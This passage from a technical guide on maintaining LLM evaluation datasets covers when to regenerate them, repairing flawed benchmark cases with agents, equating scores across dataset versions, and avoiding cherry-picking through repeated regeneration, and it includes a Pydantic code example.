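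A shop with 2,100 logged customer messages can copy that design by having a judge grade the assistant's replies and an employee grade a random 100 of them. The result describes how the assistant performs in real use. The 20 hard hand-written cases can't replace the random sample, because employees chose them for their difficulty, so the shop scores them separately. Boyeau and colleagues also derive a version of the method that reweights the data when the mix of inputs differs from real use, but reweighting can't add a kind of question that the generated set lacks.

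## When should a dataset be regenerated, and what does that do to comparisons?

A developer should regenerate a whole dataset only when most of its cases no longer fit the product. Otherwise, repairing or replacing individual cases is usually better. A regenerated dataset is a different test, so comparing scores on it with scores on the old dataset doesn't show whether the system has improved.

### Reasons to change a dataset

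| What happened | Usually enough | Reason to regenerate everything |
|---|---|---|
| The input or output type changed | a script that converts the old cases | the task itself is different |
| The product or its rules changed | new expected outputs for the affected cases | most answers depend on the change |
| Every system passes | harder cases added to the old ones | nearly all the old cases are trivial |
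| Cases leaked into training data | replacing the leaked cases | the whole file was public |
| A better generator exists | new cases for weak topics | a sample shows that many old cases are faulty |

Suppose the shop's assistant starts receiving the order date along with the customer's message. If the developer makes the date a required field, the old cases won't load in Pydantic's library, but a short script can add the date to them. If the shop cuts its refund limit from 30 days to 14, only the cases that depend on the limit need new answers. A program can find those cases if each case's metadata lists the policy passage that determines its answer.

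When every system passes, it is worth reading some replies before regenerating the dataset, because they may share the expected outputs' mistakes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a 2026 study, uses the top five models' scores to decide whether a benchmark is saturated. Easy cases can still catch a new version that breaks something, so the developer can move them to a separate dataset for regression tests, which Pydantic recommends having.

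*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that public datasets often end up in training data, by accident or on purpose. Models can then memorise the answers. A shop's private test cases are more likely to leak through the assistant's prompt or fine-tuning examples.

A better generator is the weakest of the five reasons for regenerating a dataset. It may write better new cases, but it can't improve an answer that an employee has already confirmed.

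### Repairing a benchmark with agents

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL-BenchMT*, used AI agents to repair benchmarks for models that write hardware code. Each case has a description of a circuit and a test program that compares the model's design with a reference design. The repair had four steps:

1. Several models attempted every case, and the program collected the cases that all of them failed.
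2. An agent compared a failed design with the reference, then with the description. If the design did what the description asked, the agent marked the case as flawed.
3. A second agent rewrote the description. A third checked that the new version kept the basic meaning and didn't give away the solution.
4. Engineers verified the flawed cases.

| Benchmark | Cases | Failed by every model | Confirmed as flawed |
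|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval Machine v1 | 143 | 13 | 11 (7.7%) |
| VerilogEval Human v1 | 156 | 21 | 14 (9.0%) |
| VerilogEval Human v2 | 156 | 18 | 8 (5.1%) |
| RTLLM v1.1 | 50 | 8 | 5 (10.0%) |
| CVDP, task type 2 | 94 | 11 | 4 (4.3%) |
| CVDP, task type 3 | 77 | 28 | 5 (6.5%) |

Of the 99 cases that every model failed, 47 were flawed. The true rates could be higher, because the search skipped any case that at least one model passed. Many descriptions left out something the test required, such as the module's name or an output's starting value.

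The repairs helped some models more than others. On VerilogEval Human v1, GPT-4o rose from 67.3% to 71.1% while Claude 3.7 fell from 80.1% to 79.8%, so Claude's lead shrank from 12.8 points to 8.7. Claude's small drop is probably random variation in its answers, since every model had already failed the repaired cases and repairing them could not lower its score.

The agents repaired the descriptions but didn't change the reference designs, so a mistake in a reference design can become a requirement, as with the reworded problems in *InfoSynth*. If a refund case has the wrong deadline, the developer has to correct the expected output, because the shop's policy determines the right answer.

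Wang and colleagues also looked for memorised cases by rewriting each description in four other styles. If a model passed the original but failed a rewritten version, they took this as a sign of overfitting. CodeV, a model fine-tuned on hardware code, dropped by 9.6% on the rewritten descriptions, but a Llama model improved by up to 6.1%, so new wording can also make a case easier. *Position* (2026) cites earlier research in which performance varied substantially between questions with the same meaning.

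A system can also fail a reworded case by chance. If it passes any given wording 90% of the time, it will fail at least one of four rewordings about a third of the time ($1-0.9^4\approx0.34$). A leak is more plausible when one system's pass rate drops far more than the others' across many reworded cases.

### What a new dataset changes

Even with the same generator and instructions, a new dataset is a new sample of questions. If a system's true accuracy is $p$ and each dataset has $n$ independent cases, its two scores will differ by less than this amount 95% of the time:

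$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a system that is right 85% of the time, the limits are:

| Cases in each dataset | Difference by chance alone |
|---|---|
| 100 | up to 9.9 points |
| 300 | up to 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | up to 3.1 points |

An unchanged assistant could therefore score 81% on one set of 100 cases and 90% on the next.

The generator may also change, sometimes without the developer noticing. Pydantic's `generate_dataset` defaults to GPT-4o in an older version of the documentation and to GPT-5.2 in a newer one. A developer who upgrades the library and reruns a script that doesn't name a model will get cases from a much stronger model.

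Cases from a new generator may be harder or longer, and their expected outputs will contain different mistakes. The new dataset may also favour different systems, as it did when Tang and colleagues changed generators. A new generator can also improve a test, as with the 2024 replacements for Anthropic's questions on AI risk, but scores from before and after the change don't measure quite the same thing.

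Naming the model in the call prevents it from being switched without notice, but the same model can still write different cases each time, and the provider may eventually retire it.

Regenerating a dataset can also erase people's work. Pydantic's code for saving a dataset overwrites any existing file at the same path without warning or merging. If someone has corrected the expected outputs in that file by hand, rerunning the generation script with the same path deletes the corrections unless there is another copy.

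Other tools carry a similar risk. Solace warns that when a dataset is linked to a CSV file, running `sam config apply` deletes every stored example missing from the file, including any added through the interface. Comet's *Manage datasets* describes a safer design, in which every change automatically creates a new version.

### Separating a better system from an easier test

Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new version of an exam. They solve it with equating, which adjusts scores for differences in difficulty between versions.

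Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives an example with two versions of a 100-question test. One group of students averages 72 on the first version, and a different group averages 77 on the second. The second group may be better, or its test may be easier. Twenty questions appear in both versions, and the first group gets 65% of them right while the second gets 75%. The second group scores 10 percentage points higher on the shared questions but only five points higher overall, so the second version is probably about five points harder. Kolen calls this reasoning a considerable oversimplification and says a full equating method might reach the opposite conclusion.

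The same arithmetic works for the refund assistant. Suppose the shop replaces 200 of its 300 cases and keeps 100 as common cases:

| | March assistant, version 1 | September assistant, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common cases | 82 right (82%) | 90 right (90%) |
| 200 other cases | 170 right (85%) | 156 right (78%) |
| All 300 cases | 252 right (84%) | 246 right (82%) |

The overall score fell by two points, although the assistant improved by eight points on the common cases. If it improved equally on the rest, it would have scored about 92% on version 1. It scored 82% on version 2, so the new test is about 10 points harder:

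$$\underbrace{-2}_{\text{change in score}} = \underbrace{+8}_{\text{change in the system}} + \underbrace{(-10)}_{\text{change in the test}}$$

These estimates are rough. The eight-point gain has a margin of error of about seven points if the September assistant newly passed 11 common cases and newly failed three.

Developers can run the same assistant on both versions of a dataset. Exam boards can rarely give students both versions of a test, because students get tired or learn from the first one, and taking two tests doubles the time. An assistant that starts afresh with each case doesn't tire or learn from earlier cases, so the shop can run the March assistant on version 2. Cases common to both versions are most useful when the old system no longer exists, for instance because the provider has retired its model.

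### Choosing the common cases

Kolen advises that the shared questions should be a "mini version" of the whole test. Suppose one assistant gets 70% of refund questions and 80% of shipping questions right, and another gets 80% and 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%. If three quarters of the shared questions are about refunds, they score 72.5% and 77.5% on those questions, so the second assistant looks five points better. Drawing questions at random from each topic avoids this. Cases saved because the old system failed them are as unsuitable here as they are for comparing prompts.

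A case can't serve as a common case if its right answer has changed, for example because the refund limit changed. If the developer only corrected a mistake in the expected output, the case is still usable, as long as the developer rescores the old assistant's saved replies against the corrected answer.

Familiarity also distorts the comparison. Kolen mentions a student who gets a higher score because the same questions come up again. Likewise, if the team improved the assistant's prompt after reading its failures on the common cases, the gain on those cases will be larger than the real improvement, and the new cases will look harder than they are. It helps to hide some common cases from whoever writes the prompt.

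Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, developed a more elaborate method for benchmarks that keep growing. It uses a statistical model in which a system with abilities $\theta$ answers question $i$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i\cdot\theta+d_i)}}$$

Here $d_i$ reflects how easy the question is, and $a_i$ reflects how strongly the result depends on each ability. When a new dataset arrives, the method estimates these values for the new questions and keeps them fixed for the old common questions, so the scale stays the same. In tests with more than 400 models, 100 common questions per dataset were enough to predict full scores to within two or three points on average.

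The statistical method for choosing questions needs results from dozens of models, which a team won't have. But random sampling did nearly as well on one collection of six datasets, where the rank correlation with the full results was 0.91 for 100 random questions per dataset and 0.94 for the statistical method. Choosing only the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones gave larger errors than choosing a varied set.

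A similar approach can help when a system passes everything. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a method that keeps a fixed set of questions to define a scale of difficulty. If a new model is too strong or too weak for that set, the method generates more questions near the model's level and places them on the same scale.

### When one correction isn't enough

A new version of a test may lower one assistant's score by 10 points and another's by only three. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined two versions of the evaluation group METR's estimate of how long a task can be before an AI model succeeds only half the time. Seven models had results on both versions. If one model's estimate was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). A single correction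 for all models would therefore not have worked well.

With so few models, it is hard to tell whether a simple correction is adequate. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion of this kind would take roughly 23 to 31 models with results on both versions. A developer with three assistants should chart the two versions as separate lines instead of joining them.

Equating also can't correct for differences in content because, as Kolen explains, it adjusts only for difficulty. If version 2 adds questions about a new repair service, no correction to the old scores will show how the March assistant would have handled repairs.

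### A procedure for changing versions

1. Write down the reason for the change and which cases it affects.
2. Save the old dataset under its own version number, with the exact name of the generator, the instructions, the date and the evaluator. Save the systems' replies too.
3. Copy the reviewed cases that are still correct into the new version unchanged, and mark a random selection from each topic as the common cases.
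4. Generate the other cases into a new file.
5. Review the new cases as strictly as the old ones.
6. Run the same systems on both versions with the same evaluator before switching. If the LLM judge changes at the same time, it is hard to tell which change moved the scores.

With Pydantic's library, steps 3 and 4 could look like this:

```python
path = Path('refunds_v2.yaml')
if path.exists():
    raise FileExistsError(path)

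old = RefundDataset.from_file('refunds_v1.yaml')
new = await generate_dataset(
    dataset_type=RefundDataset,
    model='openai:gpt-5.2',
    n_examples=20,
    extra_instructions=instructions,
)
kept = [case for case in old.cases if case.metadata.reviewed]
for number, case in enumerate(new.cases, 1):
    case.name = f'v2-{number}'
    case.metadata.reviewed = False
    case.evaluators = []

combined = RefundDataset(
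    name='refunds_v2',
    cases=[*kept, *new.cases],
    evaluators=old.evaluators,
)
combined.to_file(path)
```

The first lines stop the program before it can overwrite an existing file. The loop gives the new cases unique names and marks them as unreviewed, whatever the generator wrote in the `reviewed` field. The code assumes that every case has metadata with that field, and that the old dataset's evaluators suit the new cases.

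### Regenerating until the favoured system wins

Because every new dataset gives slightly different scores, a developer who keeps regenerating will eventually get the desired result. Suppose an old prompt and a new one are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a set of 100 cases, the new prompt has about a 19% chance of scoring at least five points higher. Over five regenerated sets, it has about a 64% chance of doing so at least once.

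Regenerating a dataset can bias a comparison even if nobody cheats. A developer who expects the new prompt to win may see a loss as a sign of bad cases and regenerate them, but accept a win without checking the cases.

Researchers can get a similar effect by choosing among existing datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By picking four datasets to report, they could make 46% of the methods look like the best, and 77% look like one of the top three. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of the data, yet beat the standard method on all twenty datasets the researchers chose to report. An outsider can't tell whether someone chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

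The developer can remove most of this freedom by writing down rules before generating any cases. The rules can specify the generator, the instructions, the number of cases, the systems to compare and how large a lead would justify a switch. They should also list acceptable reasons for deleting a case, such as a wrong expected output, and the reviewer should apply them without knowing which system passed.

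For further protection, the developer can set aside a random holdout of the new cases and not run any system on it until every other decision is final, much as Meta's Benchmark Factory reserves about a fifth of its tasks. If the new prompt's lead came from luck or selective deletions, it will probably shrink or disappear on the holdout. The holdout won't remove a bias that came from the generator, because both parts of the dataset have it.

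The holdout also gives a fairer score for the winning prompt. If a developer tries ten equally good prompts on 100 cases, and each is truly right 85% of the time, the best one will typically score about 90%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call this the winner's curse. They found that reporting this inflated score could change the decision whether to deploy a tuned prompt.

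Their remedy starts with a fixed shortlist of prompts and a fresh set of cases. It repeatedly splits the cases in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. With the setting in their main experiments, a prompt that scores 90% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 80%, so the result is closer to the shortlist's average quality than to that of the top-scoring prompt. A team that plans to deploy one prompt can choose it first and then score it once on the holdout.
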